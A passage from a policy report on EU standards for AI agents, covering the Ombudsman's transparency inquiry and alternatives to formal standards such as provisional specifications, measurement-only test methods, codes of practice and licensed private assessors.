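The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to get the bodies to open up their procedures, and made several suggestions. Two days later she publicised the request in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

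The AI Act has an Advisory Forum for outside views, with members from industry, civil society and universities. The Commission must consult it before requesting standards. The forum adopted its rules of procedure on 16 November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), a month after the first standard took effect.

A slow process can exclude people too. The Commission's reply lists the length of the work and the cost of taking part among the main difficulties for groups that represent consumers, workers and small firms. The European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for its work on all standards, including those for AI. A faster process would help such groups if it meant fewer meetings, but not if it gave them fewer opportunities to comment. The proposed law would require standards bodies to ensure that these groups participate effectively, but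 it would also shorten the timetable.

### Provisional specifications

A committee can quickly publish a publicly available specification, such as ISO's on AI in cars, and give it an expiry date. Approval requires only a simple majority of the committee members who vote. A committee could publish in this form a test for agents that read documents, then revise or abandon it once laboratories had tried it.

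Wi-Fi is an encouraging example of an interim standard. In 2003, while IEEE was still working on WEP's replacement, an industry group began certifying devices that used an interim method called WPA. WPA drew on IEEE's unfinished draft and could run on much existing equipment after a software update. It had weaknesses of its own, and IEEE later advised against its main encryption method, but WPA gave users better protection than WEP a year before the full standard was ready.

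A provisional standard's expiry date does not cover the products or contracts that rely on the standard. If a firm wrote a provisional test into a five-year purchase agreement, the supplier could insist on that test even after the committee had dropped it. The firm would do better to require whichever version of the standard is current at the time of testing.

### Test methods without pass marks

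Committees could also standardise how to measure an agent and let others decide what result is good enough. In 1979 the American road safety agency began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour, 5 miles per hour faster than the legal test, and publishing the results without setting a pass mark. It later found that in head-on collisions, drivers of cars with good results were 20% to 25% less likely to die than drivers of equally heavy cars with poor results. The published results therefore gave buyers a valid comparison and manufacturers a reason to improve.

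For agents, this approach avoids the committee's hardest argument, and the firm could use the results to choose between suppliers. It would do little for job applicants, who don't choose the agent that ranks them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposes a benchmarking institute to write more substantive standards on questions that JTC 21 "avoids or answers inadequately". The institute could also replace test attacks as they went out of date, which a committee that votes every few years can't do.

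### Codes of practice

The EU's code for general-purpose AI took about ten months to write, from September 2024 to July 2025, with nearly 1,000 participants. Independent experts led the drafting, so the code didn't need the successive ballots of a formal standard. A code for agents could probably be written in about the same time.

The code was written quickly partly because it left difficult choices to the companies, which write their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company can also decline to sign, as Meta did. A code is therefore useful for getting developers to disclose how they test their agents, but poorly suited to making them all meet the same limit.

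### Licensed private assessors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed regulatory markets. A government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of losses from fraud, and license private organisations to achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed organisation of their choice. The organisations would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could change a test in weeks without asking a committee. AIUC already sells something similar for agents, but no government sets its goals or can withdraw its licence.

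Credit rating agencies show how this can go wrong. American regulators relied on ratings from agencies they recognised, but the banks that sold securities chose which agency to pay. A strict agency therefore risked losing business to a competitor. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would check the results and revoke the licences of organisations that fell short. This could work for invoice fraud, where losses appear within months and a regulator could compare them across assessors. It would be much less reliable for rare disasters, because a lax assessor could go years without one and look as good as a strict assessor. The government would also need its own way to measure how agents behave, so licensing private assessors does not remove the need for a common test method.
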